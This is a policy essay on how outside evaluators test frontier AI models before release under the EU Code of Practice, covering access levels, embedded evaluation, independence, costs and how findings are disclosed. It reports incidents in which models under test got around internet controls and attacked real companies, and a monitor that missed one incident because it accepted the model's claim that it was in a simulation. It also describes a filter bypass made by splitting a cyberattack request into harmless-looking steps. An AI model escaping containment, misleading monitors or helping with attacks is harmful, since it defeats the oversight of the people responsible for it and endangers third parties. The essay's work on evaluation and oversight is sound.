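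| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, short statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Detailed methods of internal evaluations, settings used when the model runs | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

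Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 the minimum under the Code. They think the leading companies could clearly provide level 2 and control most of the remaining security risk with restricted interfaces and confidentiality agreements. This is a researchers' proposal, and the AI Office is free to interpret the word differently.

Level 1 is probably too low for most of the models that outsiders have to test. Many minor updates will be exempt from outside evaluation because they count as similarly safe or safer models. The remaining models are mostly new flagships with greater abilities, for which the researchers suggest level 2.

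Other parts of the Code support this reading. According to its recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code also requires evaluations to match the skill of likely attackers. If Northlight lets customers retrain Heron, an attacker can retrain it too, so the testers must be able to.

The case for requiring level 3 has grown stronger since January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues wrote that outsiders had not yet tried white-box methods on closed models. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. The Code's standards change as the field advances, so access that was innovative in January may be state of the art within a year or two. The weakness of "best practice" as a standard is that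 if all providers give outsiders little access, that remains the best practice.

### Why providers may not keep the test runs

The Code's ban on storing or analysing outsiders' test runs without their permission protects the value of the tests. A provider that kept the prompts could train its next model on them, and that model would do better on the same tests without being safer. The provider could also block only the exact prompts that worked, or prepare its reply before the evaluators had finished. Evaluators who use one private set of tests for several companies could lose the value of the whole set if a single provider kept it.

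But the ban can make security harder. Outside testers often use a version without safeguards, which a provider has most reason to monitor. Anthropic discovered the break-ins of 2026 by searching stored transcripts. A provider that has kept no transcripts can't do that, so the evaluators would have to keep and search the records.

Evaluators could reasonably compromise by permitting short-term storage for security purposes only, out of reach of the staff who train and test the model. The Code allows this, since its ban on storage does not apply once the evaluators agree. But if a provider makes broad permission a condition of access, evaluators can hardly refuse, and the ban gives them little protection. Evaluators who work on the provider's own computers also have few ways to check that it complies.

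### What testers have had in practice

OpenAI says it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since the launch of GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. Giving testers both is sensible because a model can change considerably in four weeks, so results from a checkpoint alone might not apply to the model customers use. With 20 days, testers could spend 15 building and debugging their tests on a checkpoint and the last five repeating them on the version the company intends to release.

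The time has often been much shorter than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after the Code came out but almost a year before the Commission could enforce the law. A week may be enough for an organisation like the UK AI Security Institute to run tests it built beforehand, but it leaves little time to follow up surprising results. At the start of 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no leading company that gave outside evaluators more than 20 business days. They base their case for longer periods largely on evaluators' own reports, which are weaker evidence than an experiment that gave matched teams different deadlines would be.

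Outsiders have also received very different amounts of information. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In another case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This kind of check requires almost nothing of a company and might alert testers to a large error, but they have to trust the company's answer.

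More access doesn't help much if testers don't have time to use it. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and returned twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

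### Evaluators inside the company

The European Commission defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It cites a white paper by GovAI, a research organisation, and the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter as examples.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives the company's reasons for involving outside evaluators. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators can examine that material and publish their conclusions, which should narrow the gap between what the company and outsiders know about its models.

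Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. Without architectural details, the team may find some white-box work harder. Anthropic otherwise encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

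Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of the company's three tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The outside specialists on this risk, one of the four that the Code always covers, therefore have much less access than the METR team has for studying misalignment.

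OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, the company named four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team will get relevant code and datasets, results from training runs, and the ability to send prompts to checkpoints.
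- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits, but it had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it gets a handful of models with their raw reasoning traces, including at least one internal-only model, and can run some of its own tests. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs.
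- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to that of a specialist contractor than an independent evaluator.

These terms are generous by the standards of 2025. Apollo Research's four months are more than four times the 20 business days in the Code, and Transluce's six weeks are also longer, even allowing for the Christmas holidays. But the terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

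Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

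The limits on talking to staff are probably the most serious. OpenAI chooses which employees the Apollo Research team may speak to, although the team can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Outsiders most need to hear from engineers they would not have thought to suggest, and those engineers can now have a substantive conversation with the team only with OpenAI's knowledge. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration, which may make others more cautious. He welcomes the four pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

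The pilots also cover fewer risks than the Code. They concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, which mostly concern loss of control. To comply with Appendix 3.5, OpenAI would still need outside evaluators for weapons, cyber offence and large-scale manipulation. A company should not be able to count a few embedded researchers as its outside testing for every risk.

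### Keeping embedded evaluators independent

Outside testers who spend months in a company's offices may start to see its problems as the staff do. They learn the company's vocabulary and its reasons for past decisions, and they come to like people whose work they may have to criticise. They may also want to work there one day. This can happen without dishonesty and has little to do with money, so the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company would not prevent it.

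The earlier calculation shows how this could reduce the value of deeper access. There, the staff missed 40 of 100 serious flaws, and 20 escaped both teams if their misses were unrelated. Now suppose that embedding the outsiders cuts their own misses from 50 to 30 but also makes them think more like the staff, so that the correlation between the teams' misses rises from zero to 0.5:

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.23

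Both teams would now miss about 23 of the same flaws, even though the outsiders have become better testers. With these invented figures, embedding the outsiders reduces that number only if the correlation stays below about 0.36. The order of work could therefore matter a great deal, and embedded evaluators could write down what they expect to find and run their own tests before they read the company's results.

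Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners answer to a public authority with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Despite those powers, a 2009 report by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks before the financial crisis. One interviewee said they had seen examiners' attitudes change within weeks of starting the job.

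Rotating evaluators is one way to keep them from growing too close to the company they are testing. A newcomer will ask about things the rest of the team has stopped noticing, but will also need weeks or months to learn the company's systems. Staggering the replacements keeps most of the team experienced. If a team of six replaced two people every four months, each person would stay for a year, and four members would always have at least four months' experience. Rotation makes little sense for a six-week pilot, where running out of time is the likelier problem.

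Another remedy is a cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not take a job with the company they assessed. US law requires senior bank examiners to wait one year. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who hopes to be hired would have less to lose by writing a critical report, but the rule would also discourage some recruits in a field where experts are few and AI companies are the main employers. The evaluator's organisation could pay former staff for part of the waiting period. The rule should also apply in the other direction, so that someone who built a company's safety tests does not assess them a few months later. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

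Evaluators also need colleagues who can challenge their judgments, but confidentiality rules can keep those colleagues from seeing the work. The METR team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it excludes the people best placed to notice if the team has become too sympathetic to the company. METR could appoint one or two reviewers who have the same clearance but never work in Anthropic's offices. Ordinary outside testers are a further check because they see only the model and have not heard the company's explanations.

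The AI Office plans to discuss these arrangements at an online workshop in January 2027. In its call of 27 November 2026, it asks whether embedded evaluators should have access to internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether companies should warn them about new training methods. It also asks whether their work should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and which risks it suits best. The AI Office will choose participants based on written proposals, and gives Apollo Research's principles and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions as examples of what a proposal could cover.

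Another of its questions is how evaluators can widen an assessment once it has begun. This may matter more than the access they start with, since nobody can list every important document in advance. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it has no right of appeal outside OpenAI and its foundation.

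## What outside testing costs in secrecy, security, money and time

A provider may have good reasons to refuse outsiders more access, or it may have something to hide. Spies or criminals could target anyone with access to an unreleased model. Every outside test takes money, time and scarce experts, and some have led to attacks on real companies. These drawbacks count against a mandate mainly to the extent that providers would avoid them by doing all the testing themselves.

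### What outsiders could leak

Leaking a model's weights would do the most damage, because a thief could then run the model without its safeguards. But most testers work through the provider's servers and would have to break into them to steal the weights. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires signatories to harden the software interfaces that give access to unreleased weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave.

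Such limits can also hinder honest testers. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and testers may copy one gigabyte a day from the provider's servers. A thief who used the whole allowance would have 2% of the model after 20 days. But honest testers may want to study the model's activations. If the model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, the activations for one token take up two megabytes. The daily allowance then covers 500 tokens, or about a page of text. The testers could avoid the limit by analysing the activations on the provider's servers and taking away only the results, but the provider might then see what they were looking for.

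Trade secrets are easy to leak because testers can remember them. A tester who works with two rival companies might accidentally pass an idea from one to the other. The Code requires a confidentiality agreement, which lets the provider sue after a leak, but the rival would still know the secret. It is safer for the provider to share only what the test requires. For example, someone checking whether a model will help plan a cyberattack rarely needs to know how the provider trained it.

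Testing can also create dangerous material. A good test for biological risks may produce a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards, along with the model's answers. Testers who use a helpful-only version of the model hold login details that criminals would like to have. The Code's condition on information security matters for these reasons, but a small university group may struggle to meet it, and a very strict condition could leave the work to a few large firms.

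The best reply to these worries is that the provider's own staff already handle the same secrets. If 1,000 employees can send prompts to an unreleased model, four outside teams of four add 16 people, or 1.6%. They may add more than 1.6% to the risk, because they use computers and networks that the provider does not control. Testing on the provider's premises removes much of this extra risk. But the testers must then get their software to work on unfamiliar machines, and may have to reveal private tests that they want to reuse elsewhere.

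Testers who only send prompts should rarely need the background check that the Code requires for people who could obtain unreleased weights. The risk of leaks is a weak reason to refuse their tests, though it is a good reason to be careful about who gets deep access. Testers who do need the check would have to be cleared in advance, because a check that took six weeks would last longer than a 20-day evaluation. A single clearance that every provider accepted would save a lot of time.

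### Tests that reached real companies

Testers can keep every secret and still cause harm if the model they are testing gets onto the internet and attacks someone. Between July and October 2026, companies and a government institute disclosed a series of such incidents. Sometimes the provider was running the test, and sometimes an outsider was:

- OpenAI was running its own evaluations when its models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. In this case the models got around controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet.
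- Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests that it regularly runs before releasing a model, but an outside partner had built the test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names the partner in the first three as Irregular, a security company. Anthropic (2026) later confirmed that the same partner had built the fourth.
- Irregular was itself running the tests in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website, as OpenAI (2026) reported in August. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for a similar incident, according to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular, which is based in Tel Aviv, as Hindustan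 Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given them internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a volunteer who maintained the project refused it.

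Other incidents had no apparent link to outside testers. *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (Willison, 2026) collects reports that OpenAI agents exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis during training, and that Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

A provider that kept all its testing in-house would still run this risk. No outside evaluator was involved in the Hugging Face attack, the most extensive of the incidents. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that agents were using the internet without permission, but the company did not understand the wider implications until after the attack. In-house testing can also rely on outsiders. In Anthropic's incidents, the company was running its own tests in an environment it got from someone else, and it could go on doing so even if no outsider ever evaluated its models.

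We cannot tell from these numbers whether insiders or outsiders test more safely. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But AISI counted actions that did no known harm, and its models had internet access in every run. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and in most of the runs it reviewed, the model probably had no internet access.

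Irregular worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, so its faults affected four of the largest developers. A mandate could increase this risk if it sent dozens of providers to the same few evaluators, because one bad configuration could then affect even more of them. However, a shared evaluator can also correct its mistakes for all its clients at once. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, and said in September that it had fixed every known issue weeks earlier.

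Nobody directly involved proposed stopping outside testing. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve the value of such testing and would review how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties for evaluations of the most advanced models. Such rules seem the right response, provided they also apply to companies' own tests.

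### The price of safer tests

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents and later resumed them under new conditions. By default, the test environment must have no internet access. Before they begin, evaluators should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that every task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution where it should not.

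All this takes time away from the evaluation. In the earlier example, a 20-day evaluation had room for six rounds of testing. If the new checks take three days, as long as one round, there is room for five. That is a modest loss, but a five-day evaluation would have no time left for testing.

Sealed environments also make tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access so that models could download tools, as a human attacker would. Tests without that access may understate the danger. AISI now plans to justify internet access each time, and is building controls that allow only some connections. It admits that it should have reconsidered open access sooner as models became more capable.

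The Code requires signatories to use sandboxes (sealed computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems. But its conditions for outside evaluators do not explicitly cover containing a model during a test. This gap would matter much more if outside testing became compulsory. A public containment standard would also be better than letting each provider set the conditions, since a provider could exclude unwelcome evaluators by making the conditions too strict for them to meet.

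### How many testers a mandate would need

A rough calculation gives an idea of the work involved. Assume that 12 new models a year need outside testing, that each needs tests for four risks, and that a team of four spends 20 business days on each risk:

12 models × 4 risks × 4 people × 20 days = 3,840 person-days

At 220 working days a year, that is the work of about 17 full-time testers. All these inputs are assumptions, although the 20 days match the example in the Code. Seventeen people is a tiny number for an industry of this size, but the supply of testers could still be an obstacle because the calculation leaves out most of what makes the work difficult.

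The number of models in this calculation may be too low. Anthropic's account of its incidents mentions at least six named Claude models that the company tested or released between January and September 2026. Some might have been exempt as similarly safe models, but Anthropic is only one provider. With 40 models a year, the same calculation gives 12,800 person-days, or about 58 full-time testers.

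The workload would also be uneven. If one model arrived every month, 16 testers would be busy at any time. If three companies launched flagship models in the same month, they would need 48 testers at once, many of whom would have nothing to do a month later. Providers could spread out their launches, but they are unlikely to because they compete to be first.

The 17 full-time jobs amount to a little over four for each risk, and testers cannot simply move between risks, because an expert on computer networks cannot do a virologist's work. Some of the knowledge needed to test for nuclear and biological weapons risks is also classified. A tester without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer would work, and one with a clearance may not be allowed to explain the problem to the provider. Private evaluators can use harmless substitute tasks, but they will eventually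 need help from a government.

Twenty days may also be too short. In Anthropic's incidents, single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. If a team did 122 runs, as AISI did, and an expert spent two hours reading each record, the reading alone would take about 30 of the 80 person-days available for that risk. AI can do some of the reading, but Anthropic found that one kind of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation.

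### Most leading evaluators are outside the EU

In its July 2026 plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission concluded that most of the leading organisations that evaluate other companies' models before release are headquartered outside the EU, as ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026) reports. The Commission called it urgent to have some of this expertise and infrastructure in the EU, and plans to pay for new capacity there.

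The Code does not require evaluators to be European, so a provider can hire METR in the United States or Apollo Research in Britain. A shortage of evaluators in the EU therefore does not by itself prevent a mandate from working, but it does make the EU dependent on other governments. ECO reports that in June 2026 the White House barred Anthropic from giving foreign citizens access to its new Claude Fable model, and that Anthropic withdrew the model until the end of the month. A restriction like that could stop a European team halfway through an evaluation. Britain's AISI was among the first to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, while most European organisations had no access to it.

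Using evaluators in the EU would not fully solve this problem, since a foreign government could still block their access. But the Commission could insist that someone in the EU be able to test a model before the provider sells it there.

### Would a mandate create more evaluators?

Supporters of a mandate can argue that evaluators are scarce because few companies have to hire them, so the shortage may never end if the EU waits for enough evaluators before passing the law. If dozens of providers needed an outside evaluation every year, people would have a reason to start new firms and young researchers to specialise in the work.

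Opponents can reply that a law increases demand for reports faster than it increases the number of people who can write good ones. A provider facing a deadline will buy whatever report the rules accept, and new firms could meet that demand with a standard set of prompts and a template. The audits of Indian factories described earlier show how poor the work in a compulsory market can become when buyers want only the certificate.

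Both effects are likely, and which is stronger depends on how much notice the law gives. Suppose there are 17 qualified testers and each can train one newcomer a year. There would be 34 testers after one year and 68 after two, more than the 58 needed for 40 models. If the duty began after six months, many of the people serving as experts would be beginners. This example is generous because people training others do less testing themselves. Newcomers from unrelated fields would also take longer if they had to meet the Code's benchmark of three years' relevant work.

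Common standards could help new evaluators enter the market. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, agrees that there are few qualified evaluators and proposes simple accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. That seems long enough to check an experienced team's methods and security, but too short for a general consultancy to become a competent red team. Christoph also wants every evaluation summary to list the model version, the evaluators' access, their elicitation methods, their statistical tests and the known limitations. A careless evaluator could still provide this information, but readers could see if the team had used only the public version and a handful of prompts.

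The supply of testers will probably grow fastest in cybersecurity, where many people already have jobs breaking into systems to test their security. The Commission believes Europe could lead in evaluating models for cyber risks because it has top experts in the field. There is no comparable profession from which to recruit testers for large-scale manipulation or loss of control.

### Fees and delay

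If a tester costs €1,500 a day, which is again an assumption, the estimated 80 person-days for one risk would cost €120,000 in fees, and all four risks would cost €480,000. For 12 models, the total is about €5.8 million a year. This excludes the computing that the tests require and the time of the provider's engineers who help the testers.

For comparison, a model reaches the EU threshold at 10^25 operations of training. Assume that one processor does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs €2 an hour to rent:

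10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 6.9 million hours

6.9 million hours × €2 ≈ €14 million

Outside testing would then add about 3.5% to the cost of the final training run for the smallest model above the threshold. The share would be lower for larger models, and lower still if we counted salaries and failed experiments. It would be higher for models trained on newer chips that do the same work for less money. For a large company, the fee is a weak reason to oppose required testing.

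Delay can cost far more than the fee. If a new model would earn an extra €1 million a day, launching four weeks late costs €28 million, almost 60 times as much. Some of that income is only postponed, but customers who move to a rival may not come back. The public also loses something, because hospitals or software defenders that a better model may help would have to wait for it.

Providers can avoid most of this delay. If outside testers build their tests on an early version of the model and need the final version only for the last five business days, as suggested earlier, the launch slips by a week at most, and possibly not at all. A provider that plans poorly and first calls the evaluators when everything else is ready will wait the full four weeks and have a harder time acting on what they find.

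Unplanned delays are more troublesome. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 and had resumed those with outsiders by 31 August. Irregular also paused the evaluations affected by its incident. If the law had banned any release without an outside cyber test, a fault at one testing firm could have held up several companies' models for weeks. Releasing them untested would have been worse, since the fault had just shown how dangerous such models could be. A sensible rule might let a provider release the model to a limited group of customers until testing could resume.

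Testing before release may also spare a provider a more expensive interruption later. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) cites Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement. He argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine.

Companies also worry about paying for the same test several times in different countries. Christoph warns that a provider could have to prepare five packages of evidence if each regulator has its own format. His proposed summary would let officials in Tokyo or Canberra decide whether an evaluation for the EU was good enough for them. Accepting it would also save testers' time, which may be harder to replace than the money.

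### Small providers

Most start-ups would not have to arrange outside tests, since the European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. But more small firms could cross the fixed threshold as training gets cheaper.

€480,000 could be a serious expense for small firms. On the assumptions above, a firm could become a provider by spending a little under €5 million on retraining the smallest covered model, and outside testing for all four risks would add about 10% to that cost. A small firm also has fewer engineers to help the testers, and less bargaining power when good evaluators are busy.

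Under the Code, small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, should have simpler ways to comply where this is proportionate, and may be exempt from some reporting. But the Code says only that the AI Office "may provide support or resources" for outside evaluation, so a small firm cannot count on getting any. The Office also has limited capacity. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, it had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the whole Office, subject to the 2027 budget.

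A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, so exempting small firms from testing would be a mistake. An exemption would also give large companies a reason to release risky models through small partners. The EU could instead pay part of small firms' testing fees, or provide secure test environments for them and their evaluators to share. The Code already encourages providers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure.

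Small businesses are also customers, and potential victims, of the large developers. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe had responded with silence. A mandate that covered only the most capable models would give most of the alliance's members some protection at no direct cost.

### Open-weight models

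An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer may earn little or nothing from each download, so recovering a testing fee can be harder for it than for a company that sells access. If a university consortium decided not to publish its model because of the fee, other researchers could not study or adapt it.

Secrecy is a much weaker objection when the developer plans to publish the weights anyway, because a tester who leaked them two weeks early would usually do limited damage. The exception is a model that turns out to be too dangerous to publish, so testers should protect the weights until the developer has decided whether to release them.

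The case for testing before release is also stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Testers have more work to do as well, since they need to check what the model can do after an attacker has removed its safeguards or retrained it, which every user will be able to try. Finding a serious danger while the developer can still withhold the weights is well worth a four-week delay.

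Open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones. In July 2026, Willison wrote that one of them, Kimi K3, could stand "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the hacking abilities seen in the Hugging Face attack. Once such a model is public, any competent group can test it without permission or a contract, which would ease the shortage of evaluators. But attackers will get the model at the same time, so this free testing cannot replace an evaluation before release, only add to it.

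## What happens to the findings

When an outside evaluator finds a flaw, the provider decides what to do about it. Under Commitment 4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory judges for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable, and may release the model only if it concludes they are. The evaluator has no veto, and the AI Office does not approve the decision in advance.

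### Who decides on release

The signatory also writes the standard that it applies. Its safety framework, a standing document shared with the AI Office, must set measurable tiers for each of the four fixed risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The framework must also outline the safeguards each tier requires and explain why they keep the risk acceptable. The signatory can overrule outside evaluators when it judges a particular model, but it must take their findings into account along with the rest of its risk analysis. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

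Some companies let a body outside management delay a launch. At OpenAI, this is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, cites trial evidence from Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. Kolter said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. The campaign notes that details of when and why are lacking, so we don't know whether an outside evaluator's finding played any part. But such a committee gives a worried evaluator someone to persuade who is not in charge of the launch.

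The argument for letting the evaluator veto a release is that the provider makes money by launching and the evaluator does not. But an evaluator often tests for only one risk and may know little about the provider's other safeguards. It also loses nothing from a delay, so it might block releases too readily. The most serious problem is that providers choose their evaluators, and a veto would give providers a much stronger reason to choose evaluators who would never use it. It would be better to give that power to a public authority that has to justify its decisions in court.

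### A weak safeguard, three days before launch

Suppose Northlight plans to launch its flagship model, Heron, on a Thursday. On the Monday before, an outside evaluator reports that splitting a request into harmless-looking steps can get past the filter that should stop Heron from helping with cyberattacks. This worked in 18 of 60 attempts, or 30%. Northlight had argued that Heron was safe enough on the assumption that at most 5% of such attempts would succeed.

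Northlight could postpone the launch, repair the filter and repeat the assessment. It could launch on time for a small group of vetted customers, if that makes the risk acceptable. It could even launch Heron unchanged if it can show that the risk is still acceptable, for instance because a separate system reliably catches accounts that make repeated attempts. But it can't keep relying on the 5% figure.

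The most tempting choice is a quick repair. Say the engineers patch the filter by Wednesday, and the evaluator has time for 20 new attempts, which all fail. If the patched filter still lets through a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing 20 failures in a row is:

(1 − *p*)²⁰

For *p* = 0.14, this is about 0.05, so a filter that still fails 14% of the time would pass this retest about once in 20 tries. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need 59 attempts without a success, and the attempts would have to include new variants of the attack.

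If Northlight launches on Thursday anyway, its Model Report must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, and what would change that judgment. The report must also describe how Northlight made the decision and whether the evaluators' input affected it. It must include the safeguards' limitations and all test results that matter for understanding the risk, so it must include both the 30% figure and the limited retest.

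Measure 7.4 adds "any available reports" from the outside evaluators. Northlight does not have to endorse them, and the evaluators keep control over publication. However, an evaluator who described the flaw in a call on Monday may not have a written report by Thursday. The measure is also subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so Northlight might argue that its agreement with the evaluator prevents it from passing the report on. This would be a poor excuse, because Northlight can waive an agreement that protects its own secrets, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to keep such information confidential. The simplest solution would be for every evaluator's contract to require that the AI Office get a copy.

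The full Model Report is due by launch day. If Northlight uses the extra 15 business days that the Code can allow, information reaches the AI Office and the public in this order:

| When | What the AI Office has | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the evaluator reports the flaw | Nothing, unless someone chooses to tell it | Nothing |
| Thursday: launch | An interim report on why Northlight went ahead and whether the evaluators influenced the decision | The model |
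| Up to 15 business days later | The full Model Report, with test results and any available evaluators' reports | Perhaps a summary |
| After that | Updates, and reports of any serious incidents | The evaluator's own report, if its contract allows |

Even without the extra time, officials might receive the report only as the first customers log in. If Northlight postpones the launch, it does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report until the new date, and officials may learn of the flaw only after Northlight has repaired it. That seems fine if nobody is using Heron yet, but less so if Northlight's own staff already rely on it.

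If someone later exploits the flaw in a serious cybersecurity breach, Northlight must normally send an initial report within five days of learning that Heron was involved. It must also update the Model Report if the breach materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable.

The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the company may remove anything that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure sets no deadline and does not mention outside evaluators. Northlight might write that testing had identified a weakness in its cyber filter and that it had addressed this before launch, without disclosing that the repair had survived only 20 attempts.

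### What evaluators may publish

The public often has to rely on the evaluators' own reports for such details, and at the start of 2026 the companies had a great deal of control over those reports. METR (2026) was bound by a nondisclosure agreement when it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Anthropic could veto METR's October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still make reviewers write more cautiously, which readers cannot detect.

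Anthropic has a METR team in its offices. According to Reuters, the company can't veto the team's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction if it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier have similar rights, but those in the lowest tier do not. A few days before Anthropic announced these terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they were worried about their trade secrets.

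OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

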